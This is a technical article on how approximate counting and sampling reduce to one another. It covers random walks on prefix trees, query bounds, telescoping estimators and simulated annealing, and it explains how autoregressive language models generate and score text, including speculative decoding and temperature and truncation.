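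The walk can also use information that the descent ignores. In a second example by Rohatgi and colleagues, again restated in terms of masses, every binary string is allowed, and each 1 in a string multiplies its weight by e. A correct sampler therefore chooses 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, at each position. But the estimate for each prefix is half the true mass of its parent, so the effect of a symbol appears in the estimates only one step later. Every estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true mass, yet the two estimates at each branch are equal. The descent therefore chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its output is uniform and has too few ones.

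The estimates one level further down do reflect the choice just made and affect the walk's next move. Ignoring pauses, the walk steps back with probability 0.65 after a 0 and 0.41 after a 1. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* applies the same walk to a language model, guided by estimates of how good a partial text will turn out to be.

### Why the walk does not get stuck

The stationary distribution is useful only if the mixing time, which is the time the walk takes to come close to that distribution, is reasonable. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) points out that on a full binary tree, a walk that treats all edges alike can have a mixing time exponential in the tree's height. At each inner node the walk has two ways down and one way up, so it drifts towards the leaves and rarely returns to the root, which it must pass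 through to reach the other half of the tree.

The weights remove this drift. With exact counts, the edges below a node have the same total weight as the edge above it, so the walk is equally likely to go up or down. Its depth then follows a random walk on a line of n + 1 points, turning around at both ends. Getting from one end to the other takes on the order of n² steps.

For inexact counts, we can check that no part of the tree holds the walk for too long. In a tree, the only way out of the subtree below v is the edge from v to its parent. Suppose every estimate is within a factor r of the truth, so this edge has a weight of at least N(v)/r. The subtree contains at most n layers of edges, counting the one on top, and each layer has a total weight of at most r × N(v). The sum of d over the whole subtree is therefore at most 2rn × N(v). Given that the stationary walk is somewhere in the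 subtree, the probability that its next step takes it out is at least

½ × (N(v)/r) / (2rn × N(v)) = 1/(4r²n)

N(v) cancels, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the subtree. Any other set of nodes that excludes the root has an exit rate at least as high, which we can show by comparing each connected piece with the full subtree that contains it. If a set includes the root, we make the same comparison for the nodes outside it.

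A standard theorem on random walks, which Sinclair and Jerrum developed for this purpose, turns such an exit rate into a bound on the mixing time. If the exit rate of every set with at most half the stationary probability is at least Φ, the mixing time is at most of the order of 1/Φ², times a logarithmic factor. Here that gives a bound of about r⁴n², ignoring the logarithmic factor, so the mixing time is polynomial in n whenever r is. The bound is about n² if r is a constant, and n⁶ if the estimates are wrong by a factor of n.

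Together, the walk and the reverse reduction, from samples to accurate counts, give a result that Oveis Gharan calls "all or nothing". If a polynomial-time algorithm can count the solutions of a self-reducible problem within a factor of 1,000, or even n¹⁰⁰⁰, then the problem has an approximate counter of any desired accuracy. So either we can approximate the count as closely as we like, or we can't get within any polynomial factor in polynomial time. By contrast, some optimisation problems have efficient algorithms that get within a factor of 2 of the best value, but none that get arbitrarily close unless widely held conjectures are false.

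Sometimes an analysis can provide only rough estimates. In *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, Risteski and Vuong (2026) convert samples from one Ising model into samples from a larger one, in which a group of sites replaces each original site. They must sample the individual sites given every group's overall direction. They can compute the conditional probabilities only within a constant factor, and Sinclair and Jerrum's reduction turns these estimates into a sampler.

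### The cost in queries

A query is one request for the estimated mass of a prefix. If the masses are exact, n queries are enough to sample a binary string of length n. On the order of n queries are also necessary, since even finding a single secret string takes that many.

Sampling takes more queries when each estimate may be wrong by a constant factor. In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) give a bound of n² queries, up to logarithmic factors, which they credit to the walk of Sinclair and Jerrum and a later refinement by Hayes and Sinclair. Hayes and Sinclair (2010) describe this refinement in *Liftings of tree-structured Markov chains (extended abstract)*. It replaces each node of the tree with several copies and defines the moves between copies so that, if we ignore which copy of a node the new walk is at, we get the original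 walk.

A line of n points shows how copies might help. If each point has two copies, one for each direction of travel, and the walk turns around only occasionally, it crosses the line in about n steps instead of n². Hayes and Sinclair claim a significant speedup for the tree only when the relative error of the counts shrinks towards zero as the tree grows, not when the counts are off by a constant factor.

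Golowich and colleagues report that several later works reached the same total of about n² queries with particle methods. These methods keep a population of partial strings and extend each by one symbol per round. They then duplicate strings whose estimated mass is large relative to how often the method has produced them, and drop those whose estimated mass is relatively small. About n rounds of about n queries each are enough. The queries within a round can run in parallel, which reduces the waiting time to about n rounds but leaves the total work unchanged.

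### Why fewer queries are not enough

Hayes and Sinclair had asked whether any method could use substantially fewer than n² queries. Golowich and colleagues proved that none can, up to logarithmic factors. If the estimates are within a constant factor of the true masses, and exact for complete strings, no algorithm that makes far fewer than n²/log² n queries comes within total variation distance 1/10 of every target distribution.

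Their proof uses a tree with a hidden bit b. Under the target distribution, the first symbol equals b with a constant probability between 1/2 and 2/3. A good sampler must reproduce this bias, so its first symbol carries information about b. But the estimated masses of the prefixes 0 and 1 are equal, so an algorithm can learn about b only from nodes further down the tree.

The other positions form about n/log n blocks. At the end of each block, an edge multiplies the estimated mass by either 1 + γ or 1, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Below the prefix b, the two factors are about equally common. Below the other first symbol, a small random share of the edges, on the order of log n/n, have their factor lowered from 1 + γ to 1. A path through all the blocks almost certainly contains such an edge, and the construction allows only one per path. So nearly all the complete strings on that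 side lose one factor of 1 + γ, and their total mass is smaller by about that factor. Because no path loses more, every estimate stays within a factor (1 + γ)² of the truth.

To find b, an algorithm must detect this difference by reading edge factors one at a time. Each reading resembles a coin toss, and the probability of "1 + γ" differs between the two sides by an ε of order log n/n. Telling two such coins apart takes about 1/ε² tosses, or n²/log² n. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, ε is about 0.01 and the algorithm needs about 10,000 readings.

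The estimated mass of a deep prefix is a product over its whole path, so a single query there could combine evidence from many blocks. To prevent this, the construction makes the second half of each block a secret key, about 2 log₂ n bits long, that depends on everything before it. Any prefix with a wrong key has mass zero, so a query that skips a block has to guess its key, and succeeds with probability about 1/n². The algorithm therefore has to work down from the root and collect the edge factors separately.

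### When the target belongs to a known class

The lower bound relies on a very large family of possible targets. It holds even if the algorithm has a complete list of the candidates, but the list has about exp(n⁴) entries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With a shorter list, Golowich and colleagues can do better. Let F be the list and |F| its length, and assume that the algorithm can compute the mass of any prefix under any candidate without using a query. Then about

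n × √(log |F|)

queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the alphabet and the error of the estimates. This is below n² whenever log |F| is much smaller than n². For a list of 2ⁿ candidates, for instance, the number of queries is about n^1.5.

A simpler version of their algorithm shows where the saving comes from. It averages the candidate distributions and draws a string from this average, symbol by symbol. Before adding a symbol, it compares the estimated mass of the longer prefix with that prefix's mass under the average. If the estimates are within a factor R of the truth, and the estimate is at least 2R times the average, then the true mass is at least twice the average. At most half the candidates can give a prefix twice the average mass, so the algorithm can strike out at least half the list. It then starts again with the average of the remaining candidates.

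This can happen at most log₂ |F| times. Once it is rare, the average is never far below the target on a typical path, and the algorithm can correct its draws by accepting or rejecting complete strings, as before.

The simple version needs a number of queries proportional to n × log |F|. The full algorithm reduces the log |F| factor to its square root, mainly by keeping a prefix that shrinks the list and continuing from there with the new average instead of starting over. If the estimates imply that the final step would almost certainly reject a partial string, the algorithm also discards it early with high probability. The acceptance probabilities are chosen so that these decisions don't bias the result.

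The best possible dependence of the number of queries on the length of the list is still unknown. For lists of up to about exp(n⁴) candidates, Golowich and colleagues can show only that some lists require about √(log |F|) queries, a factor of n fewer than their algorithm uses. They present the algorithm as an abstract model of test-time training, in which a language model's weights change while it works on a single problem. The algorithm is not yet practical because it saves queries but not computation. It has to average over every candidate on the list, and a list of 2ⁿ candidates is already too long to go through when n is 100.

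## From samples to counts: multiplying estimated fractions

Suppose we have an almost uniform sampler and want to count the solutions. The most obvious method, which doesn't use the sampler, fails when solutions are rare. In that method, we guess strings at random, check each one, and multiply the fraction that are solutions by the total number of strings. In the earlier example of 2⁵⁰ satisfying assignments among 2¹⁰⁰, the estimate stays at zero until the first success, which takes about 10¹⁵ guesses on average.

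We can't read the count directly from sampled solutions either, since every string the sampler returns is a solution. We could estimate the count from how soon the sampler repeats a solution, but with N solutions the first repeat takes about √N draws, which is exponential in the string length whenever N is. Jerrum and colleagues instead write the tiny probability of a single solution as a product of many fractions, each large enough to estimate from a modest number of samples.

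### One level at a time

For binary strings, the method works as follows:

1. Draw random solutions to find out which first symbol is more common.
2. Estimate the fraction of solutions that begin with this symbol.
3. Fix the symbol, which leaves a smaller instance, and repeat both steps with random solutions of that instance until the string is complete.
4. Multiply all the fractions and take the reciprocal.

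Of the eight four-bit strings without adjacent ones, five begin with 0. Three of those five begin with 00, two of those three begin with 000, and one of those two is 0000. The product is

5/8 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/8

so there are 8 solutions. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, as in the descent with exact counts, and the fractions are the chain-rule factors of 0000. The method therefore estimates the probability of one solution, whose reciprocal is the size of the set.

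With real samples the fractions are slightly off. If batches of 1,000 draws gave 0.631, 0.592, 0.671 and 0.507, the product would be 0.127 and the estimated count 7.87.

The method also works for weighted solutions. *Subquadratic Counting via Perfect Marginal Sampling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which estimates the probability π(y) of some string y and computes the total weight Z = w(y)/π(y). In the earlier example with weights 1, 2 and 4 for 00, 10 and 11, the string 11 has weight 4 and probability 6/7 × 4/6 = 4/7, so Z = 4/(4/7) = 7.

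### How many samples

Let p be the true fraction at some level, and s the number of draws used to estimate it. The observed fraction has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/s. Dividing the variance by p² gives the relative variance,

(1 − p) / (s p)

which is at most 1/s if p is at least 1/2. When the batches are independent, the relative variance of the product follows from those of the factors by a formula that *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) applies to self-reducible problems:

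∏ (1 + (1 − pᵢ)/(s pᵢ)) − 1 ≤ (1 + 1/s)ⁿ − 1 ≈ n/s

The last step assumes that s is much larger than n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random quantity differs from its mean by more than ε times the mean is at most its relative variance divided by ε². To lower this bound to 1/4, we need about s = 4n/ε² draws per level, or 4n²/ε² in total.

For 100 binary levels and an error of 10 per cent, this is about 40,000 draws per level, or 4 million in total. Each fraction then has a relative standard deviation of at most 0.5 per cent. Independent errors partly cancel, so over 100 levels the standard deviation grows by a factor of √100 to 5 per cent, and 10 per cent is two standard deviations. An error of 10 per cent in the product can become 11 per cent in its reciprocal.

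An analysis that ignores this cancellation leads to far more samples, because it requires each fraction to be accurate to within about ε/n. Each level then takes on the order of n²/ε² samples, and the total grows as n³. Vigoda (2006), in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, compares the two analyses and credits the better one to Dyer and Frieze, who used it to estimate the volume of a convex body.

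### Samples from every restricted instance

A single large batch from the original instance cannot replace the separate batches. If every level splits the solutions evenly, only about one of 4 million draws still matches the chosen prefix after 22 levels, and 78 levels remain. We need a sampler for each smaller instance. Self-reducibility provides one, because the same sampler accepts every smaller instance. (For text, a language model that continues any given prefix plays this part.)

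This requirement shaped a quantum algorithm by Drapeau, Banerjee and Kourtis (2025), in *Counting with the quantum alternating operator ansatz*. They tune a quantum circuit until measuring its output often yields a solution of a logical formula. A circuit tuned for the whole formula still returns solutions with all values of the fixed variables, and the algorithm would have to discard most of them. They therefore change the circuit at each level so that the fixed variables start at their chosen values and stay there.

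We also need to know the count at the end of the path. In the example the last instance has exactly one solution, but other telescoping products end with a count that is harder to compute. *Approximate Sampling and Counting of Graphs with Near-Regular Degree Intervals* (2021) deals with graphs in which the number of neighbours of each vertex must lie in a given interval. The final factor depends on the number of graphs whose degrees match one exact list. Nobody knows how to compute that factor efficiently for every list, although a method exists for a large class of lists called P-stable.

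### Following the common branch

The bound on the variance also requires that we can choose the branch. Since the relative variance is (1 − p)/(s p), a branch with a millionth of the solutions needs about a million times as many draws as a branch with half of them. If no draw takes the branch, the estimated fraction is zero and has no reciprocal. When counting, we can avoid rare branches because any solution will do, but to estimate the probability of a particular string we have to follow that string's branches, even the rare ones.

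Sometimes we know in advance which branch is common. Jerrum's chapter *Sampling and counting* counts matchings by deleting the edges of the graph one at a time. At least half of the matchings remain after each deletion, because removing the edge from each matching that contains it gives a distinct matching that doesn't. The eight strings in our example describe the matchings in a path of four edges, and 5/8, 3/5, 2/3 and 1/2 are the fractions that remain after each deletion.

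For other problems we have to find the common branch by sampling, and the draws used to choose it should be separate from those used for the estimate. Suppose both branches hold exactly half the solutions. With 40,000 draws, the larger of the two observed fractions exceeds 1/2 by a relative 0.4 per cent on average. Over 100 such levels this excess compounds to a factor of about 1.5, and the count comes out a third too low. Choosing the branch with a separate batch of a few thousand draws per level removes this error. We may then choose a branch with slightly less than half the solutions, but this increases the variance only slightly.

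### Bias in the sampler

So far we have assumed uniform samples. If the sampler is only within total variation distance δ of uniform, each fraction shifts by at most δ, which is a relative error of at most 2δ for a fraction of 1/2 or more. Taking more samples does not reduce these shifts, and they may all go in the same direction, so with δ = 0.01 and 100 levels, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 7.

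Jerrum therefore sets δ to ε/(6n), which limits the effect of the bias to about ε/3. In the example with 100 levels and 10 per cent error, δ is about 1/6,000. A δ this small adds little to the running time of an almost uniform sampler. His proof uses generous constants to allow for the bias and the reciprocal, and takes up to 75n/ε² draws per level, compared with 4n/ε² in the simple calculation above.

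A small total variation distance is enough here to estimate the probability of a single string, although it generally constrains such a probability only weakly. We measure only events with probability of about one half or more, and for these a small distance guarantees a small relative error.

In practice, samplers may have to trade uniformity for speed. Drapeau and colleagues compared two kinds of quantum circuit in simulations. One kind finds solutions with shorter circuits but favours some solutions over others, while the other makes all solutions equally likely but needs longer circuits to find them reliably. On one #P-hard variant of satisfiability, their method used exponentially fewer samples than guessing and checking, though the best exact classical algorithms still scaled better.

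### From a rough count to an accurate one

The telescoping product completes the proof of the "all or nothing" result. Given counts that are accurate within any polynomial factor, the walk that can step back samples almost uniformly, and the product uses those samples to estimate the count within a factor of 1 + ε.

The accuracy comes from the exact values at the leaves and from averaging over many samples. However, the method needs many queries. When the estimates are within a constant factor, each sample takes about n² queries, so a count with error ε takes about n⁴/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 100 and an error of 10 per cent, that is 10¹⁰ queries.

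For some problems, there is a more direct way to see why a rough count is enough. If a graph has N independent sets, a graph made of 73 separate copies of it has N⁷³, because we can choose a set in each copy without regard to the others. If we estimate this number within a factor of 1,000, the 73rd root of the estimate is within 10 per cent of N. The general theorem does not depend on being able to combine instances in this way.

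Risteski and Vuong use both reductions in sequence in their work on Ising models. They accept or reject each sample from the smaller model with a probability that depends on a normalising constant of the larger one. If their estimate of that normalising constant were off by a fixed factor, the distribution of each accepted sample would be a fixed distance from the right one, and a large batch of samples would be easy to tell from a correct batch. They therefore build a sampler from rough estimates, then use it to compute the normalising constant accurately.

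No efficient algorithm can approximate the number of satisfying assignments within even a polynomial factor unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The same holds for counting independent sets, because a known reduction, described in *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation*, converts counting satisfying assignments into counting independent sets and preserves approximations.

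The line between feasible and infeasible approximation can be very sharp. In the hard-core model, each vertex in an independent set multiplies the weight of the set by a number λ, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary count. For graphs in which no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, Chen and colleagues report that polynomial-time approximation is possible exactly when λ is at most

λ_c = (Δ − 1)^(Δ−1) / (Δ − 2)^Δ

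again assuming that NP has no efficient randomised algorithms. This threshold is about 1.05 for Δ = 5 and 0.76 for Δ = 6. We can therefore count independent sets as accurately as we like if every vertex has at most five neighbours, but if six are allowed we cannot get within any polynomial factor in polynomial time.

### Changing the temperature instead

Simulated annealing also multiplies estimated ratios, but it leaves all the coordinates free. Give each string y an energy H(y) and a weight of exp(βH(y)), where β acts as a temperature setting, and let Z(β) be the sum of the weights. For independent sets, H can be the number of vertices in the set (Harris, Kolmogorov and colleagues, 2026, *Near-Optimal Parallel Approximate Counting via Sampling*). At β = 0, every set has weight 1, so Z is the count we want. At β = −∞, only the empty set has any weight, so Z is 1.

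We go from one end to the other through a series of intermediate values of β. If we draw samples at β and average exp((β′ − β)H(y)) over them, the expected value of this average is Z(β′)/Z(β), because multiplying by the exponential factor turns each weight at β into the corresponding weight at β′.

The eight strings in our example are also the independent sets of a path of four vertices. One set is empty, four have one vertex and three have two. With λ = exp(β), this gives Z = 1 + 4λ + 3λ², which is 8 at λ = 1 and 3.75 at λ = 1/2. We draw samples at λ = 1 and average (1/2)^H, which gives 3.75/8 in expectation. We then draw samples at λ = 1/2 and find the fraction that are empty, which is 1/3.75 in expectation. The product of these two expectations is 1/8, as before. The sampler must work at each temperature we use, but it doesn't need to support fixed prefixes.

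The number of samples depends on q, a known upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between Z at the two ends, and h, a known upper bound on the average energy at the upper end. For independent sets in a graph with n vertices, we can take q = n ln 2 and h = n. Positive energies must be at least 1. A round is a set of samples whose temperatures we choose before seeing any of their results, so we can draw them all in parallel.

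Until 2026, annealing methods could run in a single round or use few samples, but not both. Harris and colleagues largely removed this trade-off. *Optimal Simulated Annealing for Partition Function Estimation* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) removed it completely, with a simpler analysis. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors.

| Method | Samples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Early annealing with temperatures fixed in advance | q² log h / ε² | 1 |
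| First adaptive method (2009) | q / ε², times powers of log q and log h | about √q |
| Best adaptive methods before 2026 | q log h / ε² | about q |
| Harris and colleagues, temperatures fixed in advance | q log² h / ε² | 1 |
| Harris and colleagues, adaptive | q log h / ε² (on average) | 3 |
| Guo and colleagues | q log h / ε² | 1 |

Guo and colleagues use a schedule from Harris and colleagues, which moves down from the upper end in steps of size 1/h and then lets the steps grow by a factor of 1 + 1/q each time. A single pass takes one sample at each temperature and multiplies the measured values. The relative variance of this product is below e³ − 1, or about 19, however many temperatures there are, because each step contributes at most roughly the change in ln Z over that step minus the change over the next one, and most of these changes cancel in the sum. Averaging about 305/ε² passes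 is then enough. By contrast, a single pass of the coordinate method multiplies zeros and ones, and the relative variance of its product can be as large as 2ⁿ − 1.

They also proved that any method that uses only the energies of the samples needs at least about min(q log h, q²)/ε² samples, even if it chooses its temperatures adaptively. Their algorithm is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when log h is at most q, which holds for independent sets in all but the smallest graphs.

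With the constants in their proof, annealing can take more samples than fixing one vertex at a time on graphs of moderate size. For independent sets in a graph with 100 vertices and an error of 10 per cent, annealing takes about 440 temperatures and 13 million samples, while fixing vertices takes 4 million samples. With 1,000 vertices, annealing takes about 180 million samples and fixing vertices takes 400 million. These figures assume exact samples. If an annealing run uses N samples, each from a distribution within δ/N of the right one, the probability of success changes by at most δ.

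Because the temperatures no longer depend on earlier results, a parallel sampler gives a parallel counter. Harris and colleagues obtained such counters for matchings, some Ising models and the hard-core model below its threshold. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the number of successive steps in the hard-core counter grows with log²(n/ε), and the counter uses about mn/ε² processors, ignoring logarithmic factors in the processor count.

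### Below quadratic time

Annealing needs fewer samples, but each is a complete solution, which usually takes at least on the order of n steps to draw. Fixing coordinates takes about n²/ε² samples, but each only has to supply one coordinate. Even if drawing a coordinate took constant time, the total time would be quadratic in n, as it is for annealing. Chen and colleagues found a way to count in less than quadratic time for several models.

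In one of their methods, each sample provides more information than a single yes or no. For the hard-core model, we need the probability p(v) that a vertex v is outside the set. If the graph is a tree with v at the top, this probability follows from those of its children u, each computed in its own subtree:

p(v) = 1 / (1 + λ ∏ p(u))

For other graphs, Weitz's construction gives a tree whose root has the same probability as v, though the tree may be exponentially large. The algorithm cuts the tree off at some depth, draws random values for the vertices there, and computes p(v) given those values. The expected value of the result is exactly the true probability. Individual results vary much less than zeros and ones, because distant vertices have little influence on v. When their variance is about 1/n, each level takes about 1/ε² draws instead of n/ε².

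A deeper cut reduces the variance but leaves more vertices to sample. If every vertex has d children, each extra level multiplies the number of vertices to sample by d, so the variance must shrink by more than a factor of d per level for the method to be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks this fast for every λ below λ_c. However, the values at the cut must come from a perfect marginal sampler, which returns the value of one vertex with exactly the right probabilities, and this sampler must run in constant time on average.

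For the hard-core model, fast enough samplers are known when λ < 1/(Δ − 1), and they give a running time of about (n/ε)^(2−c), where the constant c > 0 depends on Δ and λ. The running time is also subquadratic in n for colourings with more than 65Δ colours and for Ising models with weak interactions, provided that Δ is constant. These conditions are restrictive. For Δ = 3, the hard-core result requires λ < 1/2, which excludes the ordinary count of independent sets (λ = 1), although polynomial-time counting is possible up to λ = 4. Whether a subquadratic algorithm exists all the way up to that threshold is still open.

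## How an autoregressive model draws and scores text with the same numbers

Most of the work in the reductions between counting and sampling goes into finding the share of a prefix's mass that continues along each branch. The neural network in an autoregressive language model computes these shares directly, and they are all we need to generate or score text.

### The model as a prefix tree

In a language model's tree, each node is a prefix, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a finished text ending with the end-of-text token. The subtree mass of a prefix is the probability that a text drawn from the model begins with that prefix. The root has mass 1 because every text begins with the empty prefix.

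At each node, the network computes a score z(v), or logit, for every token v. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v given the prefix) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

The model's next-token probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Each one is a child's share of its parent's mass, which is the ratio N(c)/N(v) in the descent with exact counts. Anari and colleagues therefore describe autoregressive generation as sampling via counting, with a trained network as the counter.

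An approximate counter estimates each mass separately, so its estimates for the children of a node need not add up to its estimate for the node. We needed rejection or a walk that can step back to correct for these inconsistencies. A language model instead outputs shares, and we multiply them to get the masses, so the masses are always consistent. Even an untrained network with random weights defines a distribution that we can both sample and evaluate. Training only affects how closely that distribution resembles human writing.

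### One sentence, drawn and scored

Suppose that a model assigns these invented probabilities along the path to the text "It rained."

| Prefix | Next token | Probability | Natural logarithm | Mass of the longer prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | It | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.2 |
| It | rained | 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.01 |
| It rained | . | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.005 |
| It rained. | (end of text) | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.002 |

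To generate a text, the software repeats a short loop:

1. Run the network on the current prefix to compute the next-token probabilities.
2. Draw one token with these probabilities.
3. Append it to the prefix.
4. Stop if it is the end-of-text token, and otherwise return to step 1.

To make the draw, the software can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick a random point. If the list after "It" starts with "is" at 0.40, "was" at 0.30 and "rained" at 0.05, any point between 0.70 and 0.75 selects "rained". The loop produces "It rained." with probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002.

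To score the same text, the network reads all of it once. At each position, the software looks up the probability of the token that comes next, and it adds the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is about −6.21, and exp(−6.21) is about 0.002. The software adds logarithms because the product of the probabilities can be too small to represent. A text of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.1 each has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, while its logarithm is about −2,303.

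Scoring a text uses the same telescoping product as the reduction of counting to sampling, but the model outputs the fractions directly, so we don't have to estimate them. In the earlier example, estimating them took millions of samples, and rare branches needed the most. A language model outputs the probability of every branch, even a one-in-a-million branch, so an unlikely text takes no longer to score than a likely one of the same length.

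The last column of the table also takes no extra computation. The mass of "It rained" is the product of the factors so far, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. By definition, this is the total probability of all texts that begin with those words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to add 100 more tokens, but we don't have to list them. The mass of the prefix "It rained" differs from the probability of the complete text "It rained", which also includes a factor for ending there. To find the log-probability of an answer given a prompt, we add the logarithms of the factors for the answer's tokens only.

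### Why the probabilities add up to 1

Computing the normalising constant Z was the hard part for a distribution given as a table of weights. In an autoregressive model, Z is 1 by construction, because each node divides its whole mass among its children. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) note in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* that normalising each step normalises the whole distribution. The softmax does compute a normalising constant at every step, but it sums over the vocabulary, with perhaps 100,000 terms, rather than over all possible texts.

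The end-of-text token is essential here. Without it, the probabilities of all one-token strings would add up to 1, those of all two-token strings would also add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. With the token, the following holds after any number of steps T:

total probability of texts that have ended + total mass of unfinished prefixes of length T = 1

The finished texts therefore have total probability 1 exactly when the unfinished mass shrinks to zero as T grows. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call such a model tight, and they give examples of models that are not. In one of them, the symbol a continues with probability 0.7, the text ends with probability 0.1, and the symbol b follows with probability 0.2. After a b, only more b's can follow. The finite texts then have a total probability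 of

0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3

and the other 2/3 belongs to texts that never end.

It does not help to require that the end token always has a positive probability. If that probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1) after t tokens, it starts at 1/2 but falls so fast that only about 70 per cent of texts ever end. A slower decline is harmless. With probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a text is still unfinished after T steps with probability

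1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

which goes to zero, although the average length is infinite. A sufficient condition in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) covers this case. The model is tight if the end token's probability is always at least some function of the length alone, and the values of that function add up to infinity.

Du and colleagues proved that language models built on the transformer, the standard network design for text, are always tight. A transformer's internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, so the end token's probability never falls below some constant c > 0. The unfinished mass after T steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵀ. In practice, software also stops generating at a maximum length. An output that reaches this limit without an end token is a prefix and has that prefix's mass as its probability, so the probabilities of all possible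 outputs still sum to 1.

### What makes the evaluator possible

A program can write from left to right without giving us usable probabilities, so the order alone doesn't explain why an autoregressive model can both generate and score text. If a sampling circuit draws each token, for example, the chain-rule factors exist but the program never computes them. Finding a token's probability then means counting the random seeds that produce it, which can be #P-hard.

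The model could also generate the tokens in any other fixed order, such as last to first, and the product of the factors would still be the probability of the text. This only requires every step to output an explicit probability for each option, with these probabilities adding up to 1.

The normalisation matters as much as the explicit output. Parshakova and colleagues discuss energy-based models, in which a network computes a positive weight for a whole string. The normalising constant Z is unknown, and the weights provide no direct way to draw a string. They therefore train an autoregressive model that approximates the energy-based one, and use it both to score strings and to draw them.

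Generative adversarial networks produce sample images from random noise but provide no practical way to compute the images' probabilities. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models, in their standard form, provide only a lower bound on an image's log-probability.

### Scoring in parallel, generating in sequence

Although both procedures use the same numbers, scoring a text of 1,000 tokens takes one pass of the network, and generating it takes about 1,000 passes in succession. In a transformer for text generation, the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. When the whole text is available, the network can therefore process all positions at once, and Golowich and colleagues count the log-probabilities of a complete sequence as a single query for this reason. During generation, the input to each step includes the token drawn in the step before. The total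 arithmetic is similar, provided that the software stores its intermediate results for the prefix, but generation can't spread that arithmetic across processors in the same way. (Recurrent networks, an older design, read one token after another even when scoring.)

*Speculative decoding* uses fast scoring to speed up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model scores them all in one pass. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where q is the draft model's probability for the token and p is the large model's. If the draft model gives "rained" a probability of 0.10 and the large model gives it 0.05, the software accepts half of such proposals on average. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q. The resulting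 tokens follow exactly the large model's distribution.

How much time this saves depends on how well the draft model predicts the text. With prefix queries only, an arbitrary distribution can require about n rounds, as the example of a single secret string showed. Ordinary text is much easier to guess than a secret string, so large savings are still possible in practice.

Models that accept any subset of fixed positions can be sampled in fewer rounds, even in the worst case. Anari and colleagues had reduced the number of rounds to about n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* (Anari, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to about n^(1/2). The algorithm needs no draft model. It takes the coordinates in random order and guesses a whole block at once, drawing each coordinate independently from its distribution given the values already fixed. Because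 the guess supplies every value in the block, one round of parallel queries is enough to compute the block's true probability by the chain rule. The algorithm then accepts the whole block with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the block's true probability and q is its probability under the independent draws.

After a rejection, the algorithm has to draw from the blocks that the guesses produce too rarely. It samples a block from the true distribution by splitting the block in half and applying the same method to each half in turn. It keeps the result with probability max(0, 1 − q/p), where p is the block's true probability and q is its probability under the guesses, and otherwise tries again.

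For a million coordinates and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound falls from 10,000 rounds to 1,000, while the known lower limit of about n^(1/3) is 100. The ignored factors include log³ n, which is about 2,600 here using natural logarithms. The theorem shows how the number of rounds grows, but it does not by itself guarantee a saving for texts of ordinary length.

### Temperature and truncation

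Software rarely draws from a model's probabilities exactly as the softmax returns them. A common adjustment, with temperature T, replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the likelier tokens.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. As *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains, top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. The table applies these adjustments to an invented step with three possible tokens.

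| Token | Unadjusted | Top-p, threshold 0.6 | Temperature 1/2 | Temperature 1/2, then top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rained | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.658 | 1 |
| snowed | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.237 | 0 |
| hailed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |

The order of the adjustments matters. Lowering the temperature first raises the probability of "rained" alone above the threshold, so truncation keeps only that token, whereas truncating first would have kept two.

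Each column still adds up to 1, so the adjusted model is also autoregressive, and we can score its texts just as quickly. This works because the adjustment happens at each step; reweighting whole texts is much harder. The adjusted model has a different distribution, so to evaluate it we must apply the same adjustments when scoring. For example, if the tokens kept by truncation hold 95 per cent of the probability at each of 500 steps, the unadjusted score of a sampled text is too low by a factor of (1/0.95)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹¹. Any text with a removed token has probability zero under truncation, so the KL divergence from the unadjusted model to the truncated one is infinite. Truncation can even prevent texts from ending, if it removes the end token at every step.

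The way software reports probabilities makes this mistake easy. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature and penalties are applied, according to its documentation. A separate setting returns the values after all adjustments, including top-k and top-p.

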